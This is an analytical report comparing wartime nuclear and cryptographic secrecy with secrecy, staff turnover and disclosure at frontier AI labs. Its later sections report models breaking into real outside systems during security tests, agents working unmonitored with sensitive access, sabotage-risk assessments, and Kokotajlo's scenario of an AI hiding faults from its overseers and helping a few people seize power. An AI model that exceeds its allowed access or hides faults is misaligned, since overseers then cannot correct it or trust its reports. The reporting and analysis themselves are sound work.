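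Groves was much less strict about whom he hired. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer reported that Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, might still have ties to the Communist Party. Groves ordered his clearance the next month anyway, because he thought the project could not do without him. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, had done much the same in 1942, when the Navy refused to clear the physicist Arthur Compton over petitions he had signed. Bush argued that it was safer to bring scientists under suspicion inside, under an oath and observation, than to leave them free to talk. He thought the government might later need to control "practically every physicist in the country" with relevant knowledge.

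### The press and the public

The government had no general power to censor American newspapers, so it asked them to cooperate. Editors and broadcasters had already agreed to avoid certain military subjects. On June 28, 1943, the Office of Censorship asked them not to mention atomic energy, fission, cyclotrons or any of a list of elements that included uranium and plutonium. Groves had been reluctant, fearing that the request would do more harm than good, since any such list shows every newsroom where to look. But the censors persuaded him, and his staff read some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for slips. Near the big plants in Tennessee and Washington State, they let local papers print some news, since complete silence about thousands of new workers would have attracted more attention.

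Secrecy around the Manhattan Project slipped regularly. In late 1943, a *Washington Post* columnist mentioned a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State, and a Tennessee official said a local plant was making a weapon that might end the war. About a year and a half before Hiroshima, a Cleveland reporter named Raper came across Los Alamos. According to the Nuclear Museum, he published its name and location, reported that Oppenheimer ran it, and alluded to explosives. In the same period, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235. Agents traced their sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

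The Manhattan Project's own history, which the Energy Department finished declassifying in 2014, records more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached people who had no right to it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. Agents also handled about 100 suspected cases of espionage and 200 of sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. The count depends on how hard investigators looked, and they tried to trace every leak to its source, so it does not mean that the project's security was unusually lax.

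Most of the public did not know the project's purpose until Hiroshima, but a well-informed person could come close to guessing it. In January 1945, seven Indian scientists on an official visit asked to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. When Groves's officers asked who had talked, the scientists replied that any technical person could have worked it out.

### Congress

Wellerstein argues that the Manhattan Project's leaders feared Congress in a way they did not fear Germany. Legislators could cut the project's funding or force a public debate, whereas Germany probably could not stop the project even if it knew about the bomb. For more than a year, the Army paid for the work with money Congress had already approved for other engineering. By early 1944, Groves needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, which was too much for officials to hide without help.

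The Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, briefed three House leaders in February and four senators in June. These seven arranged for the money to pass through committee without discussion. Representative Albert Engel of Michigan objected. He wrote to Stimson in February 1945 that he had heard a barrel of what the project was making would keep Berlin burning for a year, and he threatened to fight the budget and air the rumors in public. Stimson and a colleague of Engel's talked him out of it by promising him a visit to some of the sites. In May, Engel and four other members of the House spent two days at the Tennessee plant.

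At least twelve of the 531 members of Congress had a briefing or a tour before the bomb fell. The secret held in Congress because the leaders of both parties helped keep it from their colleagues, and most members, used to wartime restrictions, accepted the leaders' assurances.

### Germany and the Soviet Union

Manhattan Project leaders expected German spies and found no evidence of any. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview*, Holloway, the historian of the Soviet bomb, says that Werner Heisenberg, the leading German nuclear physicist, heard about Hiroshima on the radio while the British were holding him in a country house. Heisenberg thought at first that some amateur had fooled the Americans. The project clearly kept its secret from Germany, though Germany does not seem to have tried very hard to learn it. Germany's own bomb project employed perhaps 1,000 people and had made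 little progress.

The Soviet Union was an ally, but it tried much harder to learn the project's secrets. Its agents had a source in the Berkeley laboratory by 1942 and contacts in the Chicago laboratory by early 1944. American counterintelligence found both groups. The laboratories dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them and posted them where it could watch them.

Project security did not detect the spies at Los Alamos until after the war. Klaus Fuchs, a refugee from Germany who came with the British team, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who was 19 when he approached the Soviets in New York in 1944, also passed on its design. The bomb used a shell of explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium, a method Soviet physicists would have found difficult to work out quickly. Having two separate sources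 also reassured officials in Moscow, who suspected that the Americans might be feeding them false plans. Agents also reported a date for the first test, though it was several days too early.

American officials did not know that they had failed to keep the atomic bomb secret. In 1944 the project's historians wrote that prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from reaching spies, according to a missing page of their internal history that the Energy Department later released (Aftergood, 2014, *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*). Fuchs went on spying after the war, and the British arrested him only in 1950. An organization's confidence in its own security is therefore poor evidence that the security works.

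The spies' contribution is harder to judge. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, copied the American plutonium design. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the spies, but more slowly. In 1941, two of them had used a paper that Peierls published openly to calculate that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235. The Soviet Union's worst shortage was of uranium, which no spy could supply in quantity, and in August 1945 its officials did not know where they would find enough. Their first production reactor later broke down and stood idle for a year.

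Stalin had known about the American project for years through his spies, but he did not hurry to build a bomb until the Americans used theirs and showed the whole world that it worked. In early 1945 his own project probably employed 1,000 people or fewer. Two weeks after Hiroshima he made the bomb the country's top priority, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, many of them mining uranium.

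American secrecy worked better for the hydrogen bomb, but the Soviet Union still built one. Fuchs had reported on one early meeting about the bomb, but the ideas he heard there turned out to be misleading, and Holloway found no evidence of later leaks. Soviet physicists tested a design of their own in 1953. In 1955 they tested another with features resembling those of the American design, three years after the first American test of that kind.

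### What made that much secrecy possible

Groves's system depended on conditions that governments seldom have all at once.

- The country was at war. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit in 1940 that he would have opposed censorship six months earlier. Editors and members of Congress accepted restrictions for the same reason.
- There was one customer. The Army paid for everything and took everything the project made, so nobody had to advertise it or win over investors. Security officers even checked the stock filings of the project's contractors.
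- The bomb needed enriched uranium or plutonium, which at the time only a state could produce in sufficient amounts. A spy could carry off a design, but not the factories.
- The most sensitive work took place at remote sites. At Los Alamos the Army censored the mail and kept nearly all mention of the town out of the newspapers. It could not do that near the larger plants, which had neighbors.
- The staff were soldiers or people who wanted their country to win. The project's history gives the main grounds for discretion as patriotism and loyalty to the men who were fighting. The Army could reprimand careless employees and remind them of the Espionage Act, which it usually did.

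Aschenbrenner's plan would recreate the remote site and government control over the staff, and he expects a frightening demonstration of AI to create the urgency that a war would. The other conditions would be harder to recreate, because frontier labs sell to millions of customers and private companies already own enormous amounts of computing power, the nearest equivalent of enriched uranium.

### Public-key cryptography

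Algorithmic secrets in AI are more like mathematics than like a bomb, because anyone who knows the idea can use it without a factory. GCHQ had a secret of this kind, public-key cryptography. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a key in private, and armed forces put a great deal of effort into distributing keys. Public-key cryptography gives each person a pair of linked keys, one to publish and one to keep private. Anyone can lock a message with the published key, but only the owner of the private key can unlock it, so strangers can communicate securely.

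James Ellis of GCHQ showed in an internal paper in January 1970 that public-key encryption was possible, but he could not find the mathematics to make it work. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined, found the mathematics in 1973. His method worked because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is extremely hard. Early in 1974 their colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. GCHQ classified all three results and made little use of them, partly because the computers of the time were too slow.

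In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea, along with a way of agreeing on keys that matched Williamson's. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same method as Cocks, which became known by their initials, RSA. None of the five knew about the British work. They started from published mathematics and a practical worry about how people would protect messages on commercial computer networks.

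GCHQ kept its secret well. It released the early papers in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died, and no foreign agency is known to have stolen them in the nearly 28 years they were hidden. But Cocks's method gave GCHQ an advantage over the outside world for less than four years, and GCHQ hardly used it in that time. The Americans got the credit, the patent and the companies that grew out of the work.

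The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, then tried to slow the public research. In July 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private citizen, warned the professional society for electrical engineers that presenting cryptography papers at international meetings might break weapons export laws. Hellman still presented his students' results at a Cornell University conference that October. He spoke in their place on the advice of Stanford's lawyers, because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. In 1978 the agency obtained a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but the government withdrew the order within months after protests.

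The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, was more conciliatory and asked academics to help him find a compromise. In 1981 a panel of the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. Some did, but they were free to ignore its comments, and the field kept publishing. Physicists had cooperated almost completely with a similar request from Breit in June 1940, but the German army was overrunning France at the time.

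## What do researchers take with them when they change employer?

AI companies have far less control over their researchers than the wartime Army had over its scientists. In January 2026, Barret Zoph lost his job at Thinking Machines Lab, a startup he had co-founded, and OpenAI announced the same day that it had hired him (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*). Researchers who change employer have to leave the old employer's code and model weights behind, but they keep whatever they remember.

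### What stays in memory

After a year or two at a lab, a researcher may know which data improved the model, in what order the company ran the stages of training, and which settings kept a long run from failing.

Knowing which experiments failed can be worth as much as knowing which succeeded. Labs test ideas on small models first, and some that look promising there stop working on larger ones. A recruit who knows that an idea has already failed can save a new employer the chips and staff time needed to find out. Researchers also develop a sense of which small-scale results will hold up on larger models, though they may find this hard to put into words.

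### What the law can stop

A non-compete agreement, in which an employee promises not to work for a rival for some time after leaving, would be the simplest way to keep this knowledge from a competitor. California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, does not allow such agreements. Justia's *Business and Professions Code Section 16600* (2024) gives the text of the law, which voids "every contract by which anyone is restrained from engaging in a lawful profession". Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5* adds that such a contract is unenforceable in California wherever and whenever the parties signed it, and that an employer who tries to enforce one breaks the law. Companies there are left with nondisclosure agreements and trade-secret claims, which do not normally stop an employee from joining a rival.

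Britain is less permissive. According to the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025), British courts treat a non-compete clause as unenforceable unless the employer can show that it is reasonable. The clauses typically last about six months, and courts would accept more than twelve only in exceptional cases. Employers can also use gardening leave, in which they keep paying a departing worker who stays at home. London-based Google DeepMind has reportedly paid departing staff to wait before joining a rival. Researchers keep their knowledge during the wait, but six months is long enough for some of it to go out of date.

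British ministers are considering a complete ban on non-competes, a ban below a certain salary, or a limit on how long they last. In February 2026 the CMA (2026), Britain's competition regulator, supported a ban for lower-paid workers and a time limit for everyone else. Senior AI researchers would almost certainly earn more than the threshold, so DeepMind could still use non-competes for them within the time limit. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission decided in 2024 that non-competes were anticompetitive, but it backed away from that in September 2025, as the law firm Hausfeld notes in *Rethinking non-compete clauses*. States still set most of the rules.

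### xAI goes to court

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has tested how much protection trade-secret law gives. Xuechen Li joined it in February 2024 as one of about 20 initial engineers. PPC Land quotes xAI's complaint as saying that Li had responsibility for components "across the entirety of xAI's technology stack". The company alleged that on July 25, 2025, three days before he resigned, he uploaded confidential data to his own storage. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's further claims that he had just sold about $7 million of company stock and that he later admitted the theft in writing. Li has denied wrongdoing.

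Within days, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued the *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). It required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for examination, and barred him from any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor and from discussing the subject with their employees. For a few weeks, a trade-secret claim thus kept him from working on generative AI for a competitor, which a non-compete agreement cannot do in California. But the ban on working for a rival was to last only until xAI confirmed the deletion of its data. After that, Li could take a job. He would still have a duty not to use xAI's secrets, but he would also still remember what he had learned there.

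xAI did much worse against OpenAI itself. It sued in September 2025 over eight former employees whom OpenAI had recruited. In February 2026 Lin dismissed the case but allowed xAI to revise it. The Daily Journal quotes her finding that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees" but had alleged nothing that OpenAI had done wrong. The revised suit centered on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. On June 15 Lin dismissed it for good. She called it routine to ask candidates about their previous work, and wrote that a different rule could expose employers to liability whenever they did so, according to The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026). OpenAI said that Li had never worked there and that it had never acquired xAI's secrets. xAI's suit against Li was still active at that point.

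A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, but this one suggests that a lab can hire from its competitors with little legal risk, as long as it does not ask recruits for secrets or knowingly use them. It is also difficult to prove that a lab has used a secret, a problem the law firm Beck Reed Riden discusses in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. Copied source code may leave recognizable traces in a rival's product, but a finished model gives little sign of whose idea improved its training.

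### How many people move

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the most recent figures, which come from Zeki Data, a British data company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. In the year to August 2026, 60% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind went to three direct competitors, with 25% going to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

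A second set of figures comes from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers. It measured how many of each company's hires from 2021 to early 2023 were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

| Company | Hires for each leaver (Zeki) | Still there after two years (SignalFire) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 in 2025 | 80% |
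| OpenAI | 5.7 in 2025 | 67% |
| Meta | 3 in 2025 | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 78% |

Zeki's ratios reflect growth as well as loyalty. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, against 27% for DeepMind, and a company hiring that fast will have many arrivals for each departure whether or not its staff are content. SignalFire's figures are better evidence of turnover, though they are older. Even at Anthropic, which did best, one in five recruits had left within two years, compared with one in three at OpenAI. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. Some leavers go to universities or unrelated businesses, or resign in protest, so not every departure carries knowledge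 to a rival.

Averages also don't show who is leaving. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI. Within a day John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. In August Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left with three other senior researchers to found a startup. Nolan's interviews with current and former DeepMind staff suggest several reasons, including cash offers from Meta and Microsoft and the chance to get potentially valuable stock in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public.

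### Meta's recruits and a startup's founders

Meta made the most aggressive attempt to hire people with this kind of expertise. In the summer of 2025 it set up Superintelligence Labs, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg often made offers personally to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop. The packages reportedly ran to hundreds of millions of dollars, and some to billions. Meta was apparently willing to pay more for one person than the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4. The comparison gives only a rough idea of what Meta thought these people were worth, because the packages also paid for years of future work and were probably paid largely in stock.

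Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026), an automated tally of press reports, counts 41 moves between seven labs from January 2025 to August 2026, 24 of them to Meta. Another run of the same tool counted 46 moves, 19 of them to Meta, so only the broad pattern is usable. The tally dates thirteen of the moves to Meta to June 2025, including those of all three members of OpenAI's Zurich office. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to match Meta's offers, saying this would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. He added that his employees were staying anyway.

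Thinking Machines shows how quickly people can move between AI labs. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025 with Zoph, John Schulman, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz, according to Contrary Research. It raised about $2 billion that summer. Tulloch left for Meta late in 2025. In January 2026 Zoph and Metz returned to OpenAI, along with Sam Schoenholz, a member of Thinking Machines' founding team. Murati told her staff that she had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, told her own staff that OpenAI did not share the concern and had been working on the hires for several weeks.

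Weng left in July. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) cites a report that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) later confirmed that she had rejoined. Within eighteen months, four of the six founders had left, three of them for OpenAI.

No one has reported that any of them passed on Thinking Machines' secrets, and a former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the January departures were mostly about money. But at the time the startup had released only one product and revealed very little about what it would build next, and OpenAI now employs several people who were present when it decided. For a company with a secret plan, this may be a greater risk than losing any one technique, and neither a nondisclosure agreement nor a lawsuit can do much about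 it.

### Does splitting up the knowledge help?

These cases may overstate how much one departing researcher usually takes with them. A frontier lab has thousands of employees, and someone who prepares data for one stage of training may know little about the rest. Li's case is a poor guide to a company of that size, because xAI had only about 20 engineers when he joined. Aschenbrenner thought only dozens of people need to know in detail how a breakthrough works. If labs already divide their knowledge in this way, rivals could hire many of their staff and learn little.

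There is only weak evidence that labs compartmentalize information among their staff. Aschenbrenner proposed that they do so because he thought the labs of 2024 were doing the opposite. The Department for Business and Trade notes an argument that employers share sensitive information more freely with staff when non-competes protect them, and suggests that some would share less if non-competes were banned. California's labs have never had that protection, so by this argument they should already be tightly compartmentalized. If Aschenbrenner was right about 2024, they had decided that free discussion was worth the risk. The labs have improved their security since then, however.

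Dividing knowledge also works best against a junior employee who leaves alone. Shazeer and Dean had jobs that required them to see the work of many teams, and a company cannot limit its chief scientist to one part of its research. People also leave together. Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki, told Nolan that researchers who start their own companies tend to bring some of their friends with them. The AlphaFold2 paper lists 29 authors, and 13 of them have since left DeepMind. That work was public, so DeepMind lost no secrets when they left, but the figure shows how much of a team can leave within a few years. A group that leaves together can combine the knowledge that the lab had divided among its members.

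Compartmentalization probably slows the ordinary flow of small techniques, but it does much less to stop senior people, who know the most, from changing employers.

### Who could get a clearance

A national project could deal with all this more forcefully by requiring clearances and restricting when people may leave. But many of the researchers are foreign, and US clearances normally go only to citizens. The best available indication of the scale is Thiergart's figure that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come originally from China. The share of Chinese nationals at the frontier labs is probably lower, because the figure includes some people who have become US citizens and some who have never worked for an American lab. The figure also leaves out Indian, British, French and other foreign staff, most of whom could not get a normal clearance either.

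Labs have given some of these people very broad access. The South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Elon Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Li is a Chinese national, and xAI says he worked on every part of its system. Labs also recruit heavily abroad. Zeki found that DeepMind made 49% of the major labs' research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23 but only 18.6% in 2025–26, as Anthropic and the French company Mistral increased their shares. An American project that admitted only US citizens would lose many of the people its companies had competed to hire. This became a practical concern in 2026, when a US order barred foreign staff from AI models.

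These researchers would keep what they already know even if the government excluded them from a secret project. Vannevar Bush argued during the war for keeping suspect scientists inside the atomic bomb project, and his argument is stronger for AI. An AI researcher who fails a background check can go to another company or another country, whereas a physicist whom the Army turned away had no rival bomb project to join in the United States.

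## What do AI companies publish, and what do they hold back?

AI labs once published much of the knowledge that researchers now take to new employers. Google published the transformer in 2017, and every frontier lab has built on it since. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion weights) and a table showing how much of the training text came from each source. Labs still publish a lot, but they are more selective about what they include.

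### The GPT-4 report and after

OpenAI's report of about 100 pages on GPT-4, published in March 2023, covers the model's exam results, its mistakes and the company's safety tests. It leaves out the model's size, the hardware, the computing power, the training data and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly in earlier years. He added that, for the time being, competition was a bigger reason for the change than safety.

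Google DeepMind, which had a stronger academic tradition, moved in the same direction more slowly. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that it had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues to let a paper be published at all. Former researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind was most reluctant to publish ideas that competitors could use and results that made its Gemini models look bad. Six months is about the length of a typical British non-compete clause, so a delayed paper may appear at about the time one of its authors can start work at a rival. DeepMind still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

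These two motives for holding back papers affect outsiders very differently. Delaying a paper on a training method does the public little harm, since few people outside the industry could use the method. When a company withholds a finding that its model is less safe than a competitor's, customers and regulators miss information they would want. Outsiders cannot tell which kind of paper is missing.

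### Scoring the companies

The most systematic attempt to measure openness is an annual index led by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, and the rest concern the model itself and what happens once people use it. The researchers asked the companies to report on their own practices. Six, including Anthropic and xAI, did not, so the researchers collected public information about them, with some help from AI agents.

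The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, scored 14. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models and how that use affects the economy. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, which makes a high test score harder to interpret.

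Part of the fall probably comes from how the index was compiled. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators for 2025, and in 2024 companies had gained points by publishing new information in the reports they prepared for the index. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had once published. AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but neither in 2025. Of the six companies in every edition, OpenAI and Meta have gone from the top two to the bottom two.

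A company that publishes its model weights may still disclose little else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open-weight models, scored an average of 30. Their customers can run the models but cannot learn from the companies what went into them. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored highest, perhaps because corporate buyers ask more questions before signing. The big American labs all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a humiliating score but gain little from a very good one.

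### What labs still publish

Some information about risk, by contrast, has become public. In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which it called a practice run. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act against its wishes and so contribute to a catastrophe. Two reviews came out alongside it, one by colleagues at Anthropic and one by METR, an independent organization that tests AI models and assesses their risks.

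By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had grown to 186 pages. It covers misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, and it raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also discloses safety lapses. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlights the company's admission that for eleven months these filters did not cover the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access. Zvi Mowshowitz lists other lapses from the report, including agents that had worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

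Anthropic was similarly frank in September about four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found them. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three, which the company disclosed on July 30. Preparing for an outside review by METR led to the fourth in August, when staff assembling transcripts noticed that the search had missed some. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

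In the same month, Anthropic published an estimate, based on ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's leaders keep this sort of fact inside the company. A rival can learn from it that the approach is working, but not how to copy it.

Labs publish mathematics most freely. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, with Claude as its author, that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model had found the argument. Proofs are unusually convenient to publish because anyone can check them without access to the model, and they reveal nothing about how the company trained it. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in widely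 used cryptography but withheld the methods.

### Why they tell anyone anything

A company that wanted only to protect its lead would publish none of this, but AI companies also need to attract customers and researchers. A bank or hospital wants to know what a model can do and how it fails before giving it work. Researchers build their reputations on published work, and a former DeepMind employee told the Financial Times that being unable to publish could end a career. In 1940, Breit promised physicists that delayed papers would keep their original dates. AI labs make no such promise, and a rival may publish first while a paper is held back.

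A third reason companies publish is that the law now requires some reports. Companies also commit themselves to publishing. Anthropic wrote its 2025 pilot report to prepare for obligations that its own safety policy might later impose. A fourth reason is that investors like to hear that the next model is better.

AI companies withhold information mostly to keep it from rivals, secondly to prevent misuse, and probably thirdly to avoid embarrassment. These reasons apply to different kinds of information. A company can announce a high score, a proof or even a serious accident without helping anyone else train a better model, so companies still publish these but have largely stopped disclosing their training data and methods.

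### How far ahead are the unreleased models?

The scenarios depend on a gap between the capabilities a lab has and those the public knows about. Kokotajlo estimated this gap in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay for the AI Futures Project from April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* came out. He guessed that three to nine months typically passed between a frontier capability's first existence and its announcement. He offered no data, but companies have since given enough dates to test the guess in a few cases.

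| Model | Inside the company | Announced | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Finished training in August 2022 | March 14, 2023 | March 14, 2023 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | By December 2024 | December 20, 2024 | April 16, 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Staff use from February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | April 7, 2026, to selected organizations |
| Model 2 (Anthropic) | By July 15, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | No plans in August 2026 |

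GPT-4's seven-month gap fits Kokotajlo's range, and OpenAI said it spent most of that time on safety work. Mythos Preview was announced only six weeks after staff first used it. The known gap for Model 2 is a month, though staff may have had it for longer. Companies chose to disclose these dates, so a model that a company hid for a year would not appear in the table. Still, in the recorded cases, the wait for an announcement has become shorter than the one Kokotajlo had in mind, while the wait for access has not.

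According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview was the first language model that could find severe software vulnerabilities automatically and in large numbers, which made it useful to both defenders and attackers. Anthropic described these abilities in detail but gave the model only to a group of organizations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The group included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and more than 40 others. Google competes directly with Anthropic, so at least one rival was using the model while the public could not.

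Model 2 is further from public view because Anthropic has not offered it to anyone outside the company. SiliconANGLE reports that staff use it to write software and generate training data. Anthropic called it a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5, its top released model, but a smaller step than Mythos Preview was. The first hint of its existence came in July, when Anthropic said an unreleased model was responsible for one of the security incidents.

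AI labs have been announcing models before releasing them since at least 2019. That February, OpenAI described GPT-2 but withheld the full model until November because it thought people might misuse the model's fluent text. OpenAI published test results for o3 in December 2024 and released the model to customers four months later. ARC Prize, which runs one of the tests on which o3 had done very well, said the released version was different from the one it had tested. An announcement therefore shows roughly what a lab can do, but customers may not get exactly the announced model.

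Labs have often advertised a model's capabilities while keeping its weights and methods secret. The scenarios mostly leave out this combination. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain either hides a model's abilities along with the model or, when it announces AGI, releases a model the same month. Aschenbrenner says little about what people would hear of the government project's results. Advertising a capability lets governments and rivals react months before the public can use the model, which makes a surprise like the leak in *AI 2027* less likely. But outside scientists still can't examine the system, and most of the people affected have to rely on the developer's account of what it does.

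Even invited testers may learn little. METR (2026) published a short evaluation of Mythos 5 on June 9, before its release, based on access through the programming interface and a small amount of information from Anthropic. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve, and the test's 38 hard tasks were too easy to find the limits of its abilities. METR concluded, partly from further evidence Anthropic had shared, that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

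### Would it be safe to train AGI in secret?

In his essay, Kokotajlo mainly argues against developing AGI in secret. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to want secrecy for as long as possible, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and a government order to stop. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the AI was trustworthy, and an even smaller group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. He thinks executives would tell the President about the project to protect themselves, since a President who already knew would be more likely to treat a whistleblower as a traitor.

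Kokotajlo thinks the danger comes from an AI system acquiring goals that lead it to hide a fault from the people trying to fix it. Most faults do not interfere with repair in this way. If the system is also more capable than its makers and has wide permissions, a single such failure could be catastrophic. A small, hurried team is less likely to spot it than thousands of outside researchers. Even if the AI turns out to be trustworthy, a handful of people still control something that could help them seize power. Kokotajlo worries that even well-meaning leaders would be tempted, for instance because they feared prosecution for risks they had taken earlier.

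He used to believe the opposite, that openness would intensify the race and reward whoever cut the most corners. He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals would race as hard as they could anyway, and that China would find out regardless of what the American public was told. His example is the Manhattan Project, whose secrets reached Moscow even though they were kept from Congress.

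He proposes that companies disclose more about their models without publishing the weights. Once its models passed agreed test scores, a company would post its best internal results. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it used internally. It would also publish its argument that the system was safe, invite comments, and let employees criticize the argument in public without clearing their posts first. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into studying the models.

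The main objection to disclosure is that it speeds up rivals. Competitors can learn from test results which line of research is working, and use the results to raise money to pursue it. Outsiders with access to a model could also collect its answers and use them to train another, a technique called distillation. The Manhattan Project comparison is weaker here than Kokotajlo makes it, because American companies do not spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos. Publication could therefore give American rivals information that only Beijing would otherwise have. A careful company might also lose more from disclosure than a reckless one, if careful companies have better security and so more secrets left to lose.

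A rule that applied to every company would partly answer this objection, since each would learn about the others. The effect on safety would depend on whether companies with close rivals spend less on it, which nobody has measured. People in the industry and their investors often already have a fair idea of what is happening inside a lab. The public and Congress usually don't, and they would find a company's own figures much harder to dismiss as hype than a rumor.

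Kokotajlo's case is strongest for test results and safety arguments, which help rivals least. It is weaker for access to the models, and weakest when the safety evidence consists of details about how a lab does its research. Anthropic and METR ran into this last problem in the fall of 2026.

### What outsiders cannot see

AI labs have gradually shown METR more of their internal information. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written in March, Anthropic supplied the full text of a safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages it had cut from the public version. In the same weeks, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

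The August risk report had its first outside review in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of that report. On balance they agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version convinced them that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

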